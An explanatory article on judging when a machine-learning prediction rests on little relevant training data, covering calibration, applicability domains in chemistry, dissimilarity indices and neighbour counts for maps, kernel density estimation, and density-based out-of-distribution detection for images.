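# Detecting when a prediction rests on little relevant training data

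## What thin training support means

A machine-learning model makes predictions by generalising from past examples, called its training data. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and banks use them to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. The language models behind chatbots predict the next word of a text from patterns in trillions of words. Training support is the amount of training data relevant to a particular prediction. It varies between predictions because no collection of examples covers every kind of case evenly. Developers usually judge a model by its average performance on test cases that they kept out of training, and that average can be good even when some predictions have almost no support.

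Suppose a calculator estimates the chance that a patient will die within thirty days of a heart attack, and it returns 12% for two patients. Ruth is 74 and has high blood pressure, and the training data contain 4,000 records of patients much like her, 480 of whom died. Nadia is 33, pregnant, and has an inherited clotting disorder, and the training data contain three records like hers. Ruth's 12% is close to a simple count of deaths among similar patients, and chance alone would typically move the death rate in a group of that size by about half a percentage point. Nadia's 12% can't come from such a count, because the death rate among three people can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. It comes from patterns that the model fitted to other people, most of them much older, on the assumption that the same patterns hold for her. That assumption may be perfectly good, but the calculator shows 12% whether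 or not it is.

Real data sets are uneven in the same way. In *Effective sample size*, Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023) used the records of 1,214 heart-attack patients, only 28 of whom arrived at hospital in shock. They point out that if a patient in shock is told only that their prediction comes from a study of 1,214 people, they won't know that about 28 of those people were in a similar condition.

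### Why the usual tests miss it

Developers of risk models mostly report how well the model ranks patients and how well its percentages match events, which is called calibration. The common measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that predicts death, this is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) calls a model moderately calibrated if, for example, 10 in 100 of the patients with an estimated risk of 10% have the event. Both ranking and calibration are calculated from each test patient's predicted risk and outcome, without counting the training records behind the prediction.

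Good calibration across a group can hide bad predictions for a few of its members. Suppose 4,000 test patients like Ruth and three like Nadia all have a predicted risk of 12%. If 480 of the 4,000 die, and all three of the others die as well, the observed rate is 483 in 4,003, or 12.07%. Calibration looks excellent even though the calculator failed badly on the three. The risk among people with the same prediction can differ from the risk among people with the same characteristics, a distinction that *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* makes explicit. Van Calster and colleagues define a strong form of calibration, in which the predicted risk is right for every combination of characteristics, but they call it utopic. They also cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for one precise calibration curve, and no test set has that many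 patients like Nadia.

Two models with the same average performance can also disagree about an individual patient. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, trained five kinds of model on covid-19 patients from five Brazilian hospitals. All five had an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.86, but the R² between their predictions for the same patients ranged from only 0.56 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

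Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, then applied them all to the same 100 patients. They varied the training sample, the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. With 10,000 training records per model, drawn from synthetic data that imitated real patients, the average AUROC was 0.93, but the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average. These models were not all equally good (their AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98), so the Brazilian comparison is cleaner on that point. When the researchers redrew the training sample and changed nothing else, the spread shrank to 4 points. Most of the spread therefore had little to do with a shortage of records,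 and thin support was not the largest reason to doubt an individual prediction in this experiment.

Training support is thin when there is too little relevant data for the model's average accuracy to indicate how reliable a particular prediction is. No fixed number of records would work as a threshold, because three examples may be enough when the outcome follows a simple rule, while three thousand may be too few when it depends on a dozen interacting causes.

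### Four different questions

A doctor who distrusts Nadia's 12% might ask whether she is unusual among the training patients, whether the calculator would return a different figure if its developers had collected a different sample, which training records produced the figure, or whether the figure is wrong. Researchers have methods for answering each question, but it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

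Suppose a model fits a straight line to taxi fares in a city where every fare is a fixed charge plus a rate per kilometre. All the training rides are shorter than 30 km, and a passenger asks about a ride of 90 km. That input is far outside the training data, but the prediction is still correct, and nearly any other sample of rides would lead to the same one. The shortest and longest training rides have the most influence on the line's slope, and none of them much resembles a 90 km trip, so the examples that produce a prediction need not resemble the case it concerns. The prediction is correct here because the city has no special tariff for long journeys, which the training rides could not have confirmed.

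A classifier can also be uncertain about common inputs. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with one official label each, includes many pictures that show several labelled things, such as a keyboard beside a computer mouse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that image classifiers are much less certain about these pictures than about others in the collection. ImageNet has plenty of pictures of desks, so a lack of training data doesn't explain the uncertainty. A classifier trained on another sample of photographs would be just as undecided, and whichever label it chose would often differ from the official one.

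A prediction can rest on plenty of relevant training data and still be wrong. Suppose a skin clinic has filed 50,000 pictures of one common rash under the wrong diagnosis. A new picture of the rash would closely resemble the training data, and models trained on different samples of the archive would all give the same wrong diagnosis. Someone who traced the prediction back to its training examples would find the misfiled pictures, but would notice the error only if they recognised the rash. Agreement between models is also only limited evidence that a prediction is right. In the Brazilian study, all five models misclassified the same 11.5% of test patients.

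Removing a particular training example can also affect a prediction differently from drawing a new sample. Suppose a model copies the outcome of the most similar record, and a clerk entered one rare patient twice. Deleting one copy would not change the prediction for the next such patient, because the other copy remains, but a new sample without that patient could change it completely. Influence functions estimate the effect of a single record, by calculating how an output shifts when one training example gets slightly more or less weight. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how different the predictions would be if the developers had drawn another group of the same size from the same population. Its example is a brain injury calculator that gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of a bad outcome at six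 months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Such intervals tend to be wider for people with rare combinations of characteristics, which is the main link between unusual inputs and unstable predictions, though the taxi ride example shows that this link can fail.

An "unusual" input can be rare within the population the training data came from, or it can be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source or population. The 28 patients in shock were rare, but they belonged to the population that Thomassen and colleagues studied. A 61-year-old of average height with an ordinary heart attack, from a country that contributed no records, is out-of-distribution but may closely resemble hundreds of patients in the data.

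Foreignness is an imperfect sign of error. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested it by giving image classifiers an imaginary perfect detector, one that flags every foreign image and no other, and counting how many of the classifiers' errors it caught. A warning's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound cases that it leaves unflagged. In the 18 tests where the foreign images showed entirely new classes of object, so that the classifier could not be right about them, the perfect detector's median sensitivity to errors was still below 93%, because it missed the mistakes that classifiers make on ordinary images. Specificity suffers when the foreign images are altered versions of familiar ones. Doubling the brightness of a set of test images lowered one classifier's accuracy from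 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

### Uncertainty that data can reduce

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much data we collect, because similar cases have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more relevant data would reduce. With thousands of records like Nadia's, the calculator could determine whether her risk is closer to 12% or 30%, but not whether she will be among those who die.

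The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the information a model has. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until someone measures the coin's physical state precisely enough to predict how it will land. Researchers also use the terms loosely. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) list papers that define epistemic uncertainty by data density, by information and by variance, which are different quantities. They also object to the habit of reading a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy.

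Even a large training set can leave a prediction uncertain if little of the data is relevant to it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) illustrates this with a small counterexample to a common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. In the example, all possible cases fall into two regions. In region A, every outcome is a fair coin flip. In region B, the outcomes are either all yes or all no, and which it is has no bearing on region A. If all the training data come from region A, a prediction for region B stays at fifty-fifty whether there are a hundred records or a hundred million, although one observation from region B would settle it.

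Young also works out what happens when a few of the records do come from region B. In the simplest version, if a share η of the population lies there, the fraction of the initial uncertainty that remains on average after n records is

$$(1-\eta)^n.$$

If a type of case makes up one in 10,000 records, about 90% of the uncertainty remains after 1,000 records, and halving it takes about 7,000. A very large data set can therefore give thin support to a rare type of case, even when the rule for such cases is as simple as possible.

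### Similar in what respect?

To count the training cases relevant to Nadia, someone has to decide what makes a case like hers. If only pregnant women of 33 with the same disorder count, there are three. If any adult with a heart attack counts, there are tens of thousands. If a case must also match her exact weight and blood values, there are none, and by that standard there are none for Ruth either. Every measure of training support faces this difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, and Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this is a problem for every major interpretation of probability, not only the one that equates probability with frequency.

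Thomassen and colleagues' study shows how much the choice of predictors matters. When age is the only predictor, a patient in shock counts as similar to everyone of about the same age. When the researchers added shock to the model, using the same records, the effective sample size for these patients (the number of directly observed similar cases that would make the prediction equally precise) fell steeply, to between 22 and 56.

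In many methods, the analyst defines similarity with a formula for the distance between two cases. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, imagine a judge who has a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They distinguish two reasons to set the prediction aside: the data contain too few similar people, or they contain enough but those people's outcomes varied. Their method leaves the choice of distance open, so the analyst must still decide, for instance, how many years' difference in age counts as much as one earlier conviction. That decision can greatly change how many people in the data count as similar to the defendant.

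Other methods measure similarity using the model's internal representations. A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, which is a point in its feature space. Distances in this space reflect the distinctions that helped the network with its training task, and may ignore all others. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. A standard distance score in feature space separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs landed among the cats, so the score made them look well supported by the training data.

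For language models, similarity can be judged from the training text itself. For example, we can estimate how much the training text contained about a small town by counting the passages that mention its name. This requires no distance formula or access to the network. But the count misses passages that describe the town without naming it and includes passages about other towns with the same name.

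## Distance to training cases and the number of cases nearby

The oldest way to judge how much relevant training data supports a prediction is to measure how far the new case lies from the training cases. Chemists do this with quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a chemical's properties, such as toxicity, from numerical descriptions of its molecules. A model fitted to one family of compounds may be useless for another, so chemists specify an applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which they consider the model's predictions reliable.

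### The applicability domain in chemistry

In November 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles for validating QSAR models meant for regulatory use, the third of which requires a defined domain of applicability. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) explain in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* that REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, has since 2007 allowed QSAR predictions where experimental data are insufficient, provided that the user justifies the model's validity. A model's domain therefore affects whether its predictions can replace a laboratory test.

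The OECD principle leaves the choice of method to the modeller. The crudest method accepts any compound whose measurements all fall between the lowest and highest values in the training data. But the box defined by these limits can contain large regions with no training compounds. For one model that Sahigara and colleagues studied, the box excluded only 2 of 203 test compounds.

Other methods look at a compound's neighbours. For each training compound, the modeller calculates the average distance to its $k$ nearest training compounds (often five), then takes the mean $\bar D$ and standard deviation $s$ of all these averages. The threshold is

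$$T=\bar D+Zs,$$

and $Z$ is usually 0.5. A new compound is outside the domain if its own average distance to its $k$ nearest training compounds is greater than $T$. This is a strict rule. If the averages followed a bell curve, about 31% of the training compounds would fall outside their own domain.

Sahigara and colleagues tried this rule on two models that predict how strongly chemicals accumulate in living organisms, both trained on 378 compounds. For the first model, the rule excluded 14 of 95 test compounds from the same collection, but the model's typical error on those 14 was 0.11 smaller, on a logarithmic scale, than on the compounds it kept. The rule did better on 108 compounds from a different collection, which resembled the training data less. It excluded 31 of them, and the typical error on these was 0.52 larger. The samples are small, but they suggest that distance is more useful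 for detecting compounds unlike the training data than for ranking those that resemble it.

Many published models have no stated domain. Evangelista and Papa (2025), in *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, examined 86 models that predict whether chemicals disrupt the thyroid hormone system, and found no explicitly defined domain for 32 of them (about 37%). They call this alarming, although a few of the 32 covered such a narrow class of chemicals that the limits were fairly obvious. Among the models with a domain, the most common method was leverage, which measures how far a compound lies from the centre of the training data. Leverage has the same weakness as the box, because a compound can be close to the centre and still have no training compound near it.

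### The dissimilarity index and the area of applicability

Environmental scientists face a similar problem when they make maps. They might count plant species at a few hundred sites, train a model to predict the count from climate data, and then apply it to a whole continent, including deserts and mountains where nobody took a sample. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a dissimilarity index to show where such a map goes beyond its data. It measures distance in the predictors, such as temperature and rainfall, so two places on different continents can be close together if their climates match. The calculation has four steps:

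1. Standardise each predictor by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that millimetres of rain and degrees of temperature are on a common scale.
2. Multiply each predictor $j$ by a weight $w_j$ for its importance to the model. Meyer and Pebesma measured importance by shuffling a predictor's values and recording how much the model's squared error grew.
3. Calculate the distance from the new location $k$ to every training point $i$, and keep the smallest:

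$$d_k=\min_i\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_{kj}-x_{ij})^2}.$$

4. Divide by $\bar d$, the average distance between all pairs of training points, to get $\mathrm{DI}_k=d_k/\bar d$.

In Meyer and Pebesma's worked example, the new location is 2.46 units from the nearest training point, and the average distance between training points is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. An index above 1 means that the new location is further from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average. An index of 0 means that its predictor values are identical to those of a training point.

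Meyer and Pebesma turned the index into a boundary by defining the area of applicability as the area where the model's cross-validation error holds on average. In cross-validation, the modeller splits the data into parts called folds and tests the model on each fold after training it on the rest. Meyer and Pebesma therefore calculated each training point's index using only points from other folds, since the model was trained on those points before being tested on that one. To choose a cut-off, they simulated 972 mapping tasks in Europe with an invented variable whose true value they knew everywhere. The best cut-off was the 95th percentile of the training points' index values. With this cut-off, the average gap between the cross-validation error and the true error inside the area was 0.002, for a variable that ran from 0 to 1 in their case study.

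In that case study, a model trained on 50 locations had a cross-validation error of 0.08. Its true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error at each location. Disagreement among the model's 500 decision trees showed a different pattern from the errors, and trees trained on the same data can make similar predictions for a place that the data don't cover.

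The rule for the cut-off changed between the 2020 preprint and the version published in 2021. *waywiser* (Mahoney, 2023) describes the published cut-off as the 75th percentile of the training points' index values plus 1.5 times their interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.3, the cut-off is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The old rule always left about 5% of the training points outside the boundary, however evenly they were spread, whereas the new one leaves out only points that are unusually isolated compared with the rest. Mahoney's software gives slightly higher cut-offs than the original program because it standardises each fold separately. None of these cut-offs comes with a guaranteed error rate, whereas conformal prediction provides one by ranking a new case against held-out cases.

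The boundary also depends on how the modeller forms the cross-validation folds. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. When they assigned points to folds at random, nearly every test point had a close neighbour in the training folds, so the cross-validation error was 0.021 and the area of applicability was small. When they held out whole clusters, the error rose to 0.039 and the area grew considerably. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area. Whether a location is inside the area therefore depends on how much accuracy the modeller claims for the map.

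### Counting the neighbours

The dissimilarity index depends only on the nearest training point, so it has the same value whether that point is alone or has 39 others beside it. A prediction that rests on a single point is more fragile, since one faulty measurement could spoil it. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledged this weakness in 2020. Five years later, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, proposed counting all the training points within the cut-off distance $T$:

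$$\mathrm{LPD}_k=\#\{\,i : d(k,i)/\bar d\le T\,\}.$$

This count is called the local data point density. $T$ is the largest index value among the training points after outliers are removed by the published rule. A location with a count of 0 is outside the area of applicability, and the counts within the area show how well the data cover each part of it.

Schumacher and colleagues tested the count in another simulation of Europe, with 100 training locations and 82,405 locations to predict. Even inside the area of applicability, errors were larger where the count was low, and exceeded the cross-validation error. The researchers then used cross-validation results to predict the error from either the index or the count, and compared these predictions with the true errors. The count was clearly the better predictor, particularly for clustered data. When the training locations were scattered at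 random, R² was 0.74 for the count and 0.57 for the index. When the locations formed ten clusters, the values were 0.71 and 0.40, respectively. However, the count greatly overestimated the error in some regions. These R² values describe average errors across groups of locations with similar scores. Errors at single locations vary more, so a low count is weaker evidence about any one of them.

Their case study mapped the number of plant species across South America from 703 training sites. The count of nearby training sites ranged from 0 to 163 across the map, with an average of 50. In the western Amazon the index was low, which would suggest good support, but the count was also low because few sites other than the nearest had a similar climate. Nobody knows the true number of species at each of the 226,962 mapped locations, so the example can't show whether predictions are worse where the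 count is low, though it does show where a field team might collect more data.

Counting within a fixed radius has an awkward feature, which is that a training point just inside the radius counts fully and one just outside doesn't count at all. Askanazi and Grinberg (2023), in *Distance-based Analysis of Machine Learning Prediction Reliability for Datasets in Materials Science*, avoid the radius by giving every training point a weight that falls with distance. Their score for a new case $i$ is

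$$D_i=\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/d_{ij}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is its distance to training case $j$. One neighbour at distance 1 gives a score of 1, and forty neighbours at distance 1 give 0.025. They tested the score on 12 small data sets, seven of them from materials science, and prediction errors tended to rise with it in 11. The formula has its own oddity, though. A thousand cases at distance 100 count as much as ten at distance 1, so a large mass of barely relevant data can make a case look well supported.

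### Near the data, and accurate there

A prediction can be unreliable even when many training cases are nearby, if the model predicts those cases badly. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) uses two principles that it credits to Saria and Subbaswamy. Under the density principle, a new case should be close to the training data. Under the local fit principle, the model should also be accurate on the training cases closest to it. The paper applies the second principle by averaging the model's errors on three nearby training points and marking a forecast as unreliable if that average is at least twice the 90th percentile of all training errors. The typical error of the marked forecasts was 0.6 to 1.5 times greater than average.

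Checking local fit on training data can be misleading, because a flexible model may have memorised the data. For example, a model that copies the outcome of the most similar record makes no errors on its own training cases, so it would pass this check everywhere. It is better to use cross-validation errors, because each one comes from a model that was not trained on the case it predicts.

*Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019) applies the same two criteria to single predictions, but measures closeness by comparing the directions in which training points pull the model's parameters. In a simulated curve-fitting example, points that pulled in similar directions were not always close together on the horizontal axis, so closeness in this sense is different from having similar inputs.

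Shahbazi and Asudeh turn their two reasons for distrusting a prediction, too few similar cases and mixed outcomes, into numbers. They first find the distance from the new case to its $k$-th nearest training record, and calculate $r$, the share of training records for which the same distance is no larger. They then compare $r$ with an estimate of how many records are outliers. Their example has ten records and $k=2$, and an analyst estimates that 20% of the records are outliers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The new case is further from its second neighbour than nine of the ten records are from theirs, so $r=0.9$. The probability that the case is an outlier is then

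$$P_o=\Phi\left(\frac{0.9-0.8}{0.1}\right)=\Phi(1)\approx 0.84,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.8 is the share of records that are not outliers.

The second ingredient, $P_u$, measures how mixed the neighbours' outcomes are. For yes-or-no outcomes it is their entropy, which is 0 if all the neighbours had the same outcome and 1 if they split evenly. Shahbazi and Asudeh combine the two in a strong and a weak measure of distrust:

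$$\mathrm{SDT}=P_oP_u,\qquad \mathrm{WDT}=P_o+P_u-P_oP_u.$$

The strong measure is high only if the case is isolated and its neighbours have different outcomes, while either condition alone raises the weak measure. If the neighbours in the example all had the same outcome, the strong measure would be 0 and the weak one 0.84. If their outcomes were evenly split, the strong measure would be 0.84 and the weak one 1.

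These numbers are better treated as scores than as probabilities. Ten neighbours whose outcomes split eight to two already give a $P_u$ of 0.72. The formulas also assume that isolation and disagreement are independent, which seems doubtful, since an isolated case's neighbours come from a wider region, where outcomes are more likely to differ. Shahbazi and Asudeh report that models made more errors on cases with higher distrust values. But for five of their seven real data sets, they moved the outliers from the training data to the test set, so isolated cases were more common in those tests than in ordinary use.

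Both measures depend only on the data, so they are the same for every model trained on it. An analyst can calculate them before choosing a model, but can't use them to detect errors that come from the model itself. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, a new case may have hundreds of neighbours with nearly identical outcomes and still get a bad prediction. Checking the line's errors on those neighbours would reveal the problem.

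### Irrelevant and missing variables

Any variable in a distance formula can increase the distance between two cases, even if it is unrelated to the outcome. If a hospital included the last digit of each patient's phone number, otherwise identical patients would look different. Weighting variables by importance helps reduce this effect. In Meyer and Pebesma's case study, the correlation between the index and the error was 0.71 with the weights and 0.62 without them. Overlapping variables also distort distance. A formula that includes weight in both kilograms and pounds, for example, counts the same difference twice. Askanazi and Grinberg removed such overlaps by subtracting from each variable whatever the earlier ones already accounted for. Together with importance weights, this made the link between distance and error clearer in seven of their 12 data sets, including four where a weak or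 absent link became strong.

Importance weights can mislead for rare cases, however. Almost nobody in the training data shares Nadia's clotting disorder. Shuffling that variable changes very few records, so the model's average error hardly changes and the disorder gets a tiny weight. If the model never learned to use the disorder, the weight is zero. Her distance to other young women would then ignore the main difference between her and them, and the index could overstate how well the training data supports her prediction. An analyst could avoid this by asking doctors to set the weights, which Meyer and Pebesma also suggest.

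Weighting can't make up for a variable that nobody recorded. Askanazi and Grinberg found no link between distance and error in just one data set, on the area burned by forest fires. They think this is probably because its variables are poor predictors of how far a fire will spread. A new fire could resemble dozens of earlier ones on every recorded variable but differ on an unrecorded one that affects how far it spreads. Most of the error in such data has little to do with coverage, so a measure of coverage can't predict it.

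### Smooth laws and many dimensions

In the taxi example, if the training rides were spread evenly from 0 to 30 km, the average distance between two of them would be 10 km, and the 90 km ride would be 60 km from the nearest one. The dissimilarity index would be 60/10 = 6, far beyond any reasonable cut-off, even though the straight line still predicts the fare exactly at 90 km.

The index would also be 6 if the company replaced the line with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A forest can't continue a trend past the edge of its data. With a fixed charge of €4 and a rate of €2 per kilometre, the line would predict the correct fare of €184, but the forest would predict about €64, the fare for the longest ride it was trained on. The error therefore depends on the model as well as on the data and the distance. Meyer and Pebesma accept that distant cases don't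 always have large errors, but they argue for excluding them because nobody can check the predictions without data from that region. That is a sensible policy for a conservation map, but some of the excluded predictions will be right.

Distance becomes less informative as the number of variables grows. If data are spread evenly over a cube with one dimension for each variable, a smaller cube that holds 1% of the data covers 10% of each variable's range when there are two variables. With ten variables, it covers 63% of each range ($0.01^{1/10}\approx 0.63$), so the nearest 1% of cases are hardly local.

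Distances also become more alike. If two cases differ in $p$ independent variables, each with a standard normal distribution, the squared distance between them has a mean of $2p$ and a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2p}$. The spread relative to the mean is therefore

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2p}}{2p}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{p}},$$

which is 100% for two variables but only 10% for 200. With 200 such variables, the nearest training case is not much closer than an average one, and a small change in the cut-off can take a neighbour count from almost none of the data to almost all of it.

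Real variables are usually correlated, so the problem is often milder than this calculation implies. Even so, the successful tests on maps involved few variables. Schumacher and colleagues used 19 climate variables in their simulation and five predictors in their South American model. They recommend the neighbour count for data with many predictors because it is easier to compute than standard density estimates, but it relies on the same distances and so has the same weakness. Computing the distances is also a burden, since the South American map alone required about 160 million of them.

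For photographs, the variables are the brightness values of thousands or millions of pixels. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change most of these values, so two pictures of the same cat may be further apart than pictures of a cat and a dog against the same background. Researchers therefore usually measure the distance between images in a network's feature space instead.

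## Density estimates and distances in a network's features

A neighbour count gives a crude estimate of probability density, which is the probability per unit of length near a given point (or per unit of area or volume, when there are more variables). If 3% of a hospital's heart-attack patients are between 70 and 71 years old, the density of age there is about 0.03 per year. Unlike a probability, a density can be greater than 1. The density in this example is about 3 per century if age is measured in centuries. Adding up the density over a range of values gives the probability of that range.

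### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation places a small hump, called a kernel, on every training case and adds the humps together. With $n$ training cases and $p$ variables, the estimate at a point $x$ is

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{n h^p}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the humps. A common choice for one variable is the Epanechnikov kernel, $K(u)=\tfrac34(1-u^2)$ for $u$ between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Suppose the training data contain patients aged 60, 62 and 65, and the bandwidth is five years. At age 61 the three kernels contribute 0.72, 0.72 and 0.27, so the density is 1.71 / (3 × 5) = 0.114 per year. At Nadia's age of 33 it is zero. Closer patients count for more, and their contribution fades with distance instead of stopping abruptly at a fixed radius.

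Density reflects the share of the data near a point, not the number of cases there. If the hospital collected ten times as many records from the same population, the density at each age would stay about the same, but each patient's prediction would rest on ten times as many similar cases. Assessing training support therefore requires both the density and the size of the data set.

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether kernel density can tell when a model will fail. They used four collections of materials data, on subjects such as the strength of steels and the temperatures at which superconductors work, plus one artificial data set, and trained four kinds of model on each. Their score for a new material is

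$$d=1-\frac{\hat f(x)}{\max_i \hat f(x_i)},$$

which is 0 at the densest training point and 1 where the estimated density is zero. Random test cases would mostly have resembled the training data, so the researchers also sorted the materials into clusters and held out whole clusters. They counted a prediction as sound if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean.

The clearest success was with data on how easily atoms move through metals. Overall, 57% of a random forest's predictions were sound. The best density cut-off accepted 89% of the sound predictions, and 96% of the predictions it accepted were sound. Schultz and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise the F1 score, a kind of average of these two percentages, and it was above 0.7 for 18 of the 20 combinations of data and model. But in seven of the 20, the chosen cut-off accepted all or nearly all the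 predictions, and F1 still reached 0.85 in one of them because most of the predictions were sound. Density ranked the predictions better than chance in all 20.

It worked better for groups of predictions. Schultz and colleagues sorted the test cases into ten bins by $d$, and in 16 of the 20 combinations a cut-off perfectly separated the bins with acceptable errors from the others. This is an easy test because there are only ten bins and the cut-off was fitted to them. They warn that it may overfit.

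They also checked the models' error bars, which came from the disagreement among each model's component parts. Error bars tended to be less accurate where the density was low, but the link was weaker. Density separated good from bad error bars perfectly in nine of the 20 combinations, and F1 was above 0.7 in 11. Even a weak link matters, because error bars used to reveal bad predictions may fail in the same sparse regions as the predictions.

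In *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024) built this check into public models of 33 materials properties. Each prediction comes with two labels, one for whether the material is close enough to the training data to trust the prediction and one for whether it is close enough to trust the error bar. None of the models uses more than 50 variables, which is probably wise, because in the 2025 tests, using larger sets of up to 1,000 variables instead of 25 or 50 lowered F1 by about 0.09.

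### Photographs and house numbers

A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, far too many for kernel density estimation. Researchers instead train deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn a density from examples and can sample new ones from it. The idea of rejecting low-density inputs goes back at least to 1994, and these networks seemed to make it practical for images.

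In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found a serious problem with density estimates. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave pictures of house numbers a much higher density than new CIFAR-10 photographs, when it should have given them a lower one. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density, the photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical photograph.

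Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, as did Glow models trained on faces or on ImageNet. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers correctly gave photographs a lower density. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the same failure.

Density estimates from models much simpler than neural networks can fail too. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the pixels of CIFAR-10. When they used its density to detect house numbers, the AUROC was 0.02, so in 98% of random pairs of a house number and a CIFAR-10 photograph, the house number had the higher density. Flagging high densities instead of low ones would detect house numbers very well but faces badly, since flagging low densities had an AUROC of 0.77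 for faces.

Glow assigns the pictures of house numbers higher density partly because they vary less than the photographs. In its internal coordinates they lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest. It is odd, though, that the training photographs do not lie there too.

### Dense is not the same as typical

A sample from a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions is a list of 1,000 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The distribution's density is highest at the origin, where all the numbers are zero. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared numbers, which has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45. Almost all samples therefore lie far from the densest point, at a distance of about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$, and about 95% of them are between 30.2 and 33.0 away.

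The reason is that there is so little volume near the centre. At half the usual distance, 15.8, the density is about $10^{163}$ times higher than at 31.6. But a thin shell at 15.8 has $2^{999}$ (about $10^{301}$) times less volume than one of the same thickness at 31.6, so a sample is about $10^{138}$ times less likely to land in the inner shell. Similarly, if a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect that the coin had a different bias.

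Information theorists call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set. It consists of points whose log density is close to the average log density of samples, so a point can be atypical because its density is too high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for a batch of $M$ inputs. The test flags the batch if

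$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log f(x_m)-\hat H\right|>\epsilon,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log f$ over the training data. To set $\epsilon$, the researchers drew many batches from held-out data of the familiar kind and chose a value that about 1% of them would exceed.

For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. It did worse when the model was trained on ImageNet and the foreign images came from CIFAR-10, flagging 2% of pairs, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25. With a model trained on faces, it could not reliably detect CIFAR-10 images, because the two sets of images had almost the same distribution of densities.

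A method that needs a batch of 25 inputs doesn't help a doctor who has to decide about one patient. For single images, Wang and colleagues tried a two-sided rule that treats both unusually high and unusually low densities as suspicious. With a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, the rule raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it for faces from 0.88 to 0.77. They also found that a check for leftover correlations between pixels, based on the plain Gaussian, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95. A method can evidently do well on this popular benchmark by detecting differences in texture, without using any information about what the pictures show.

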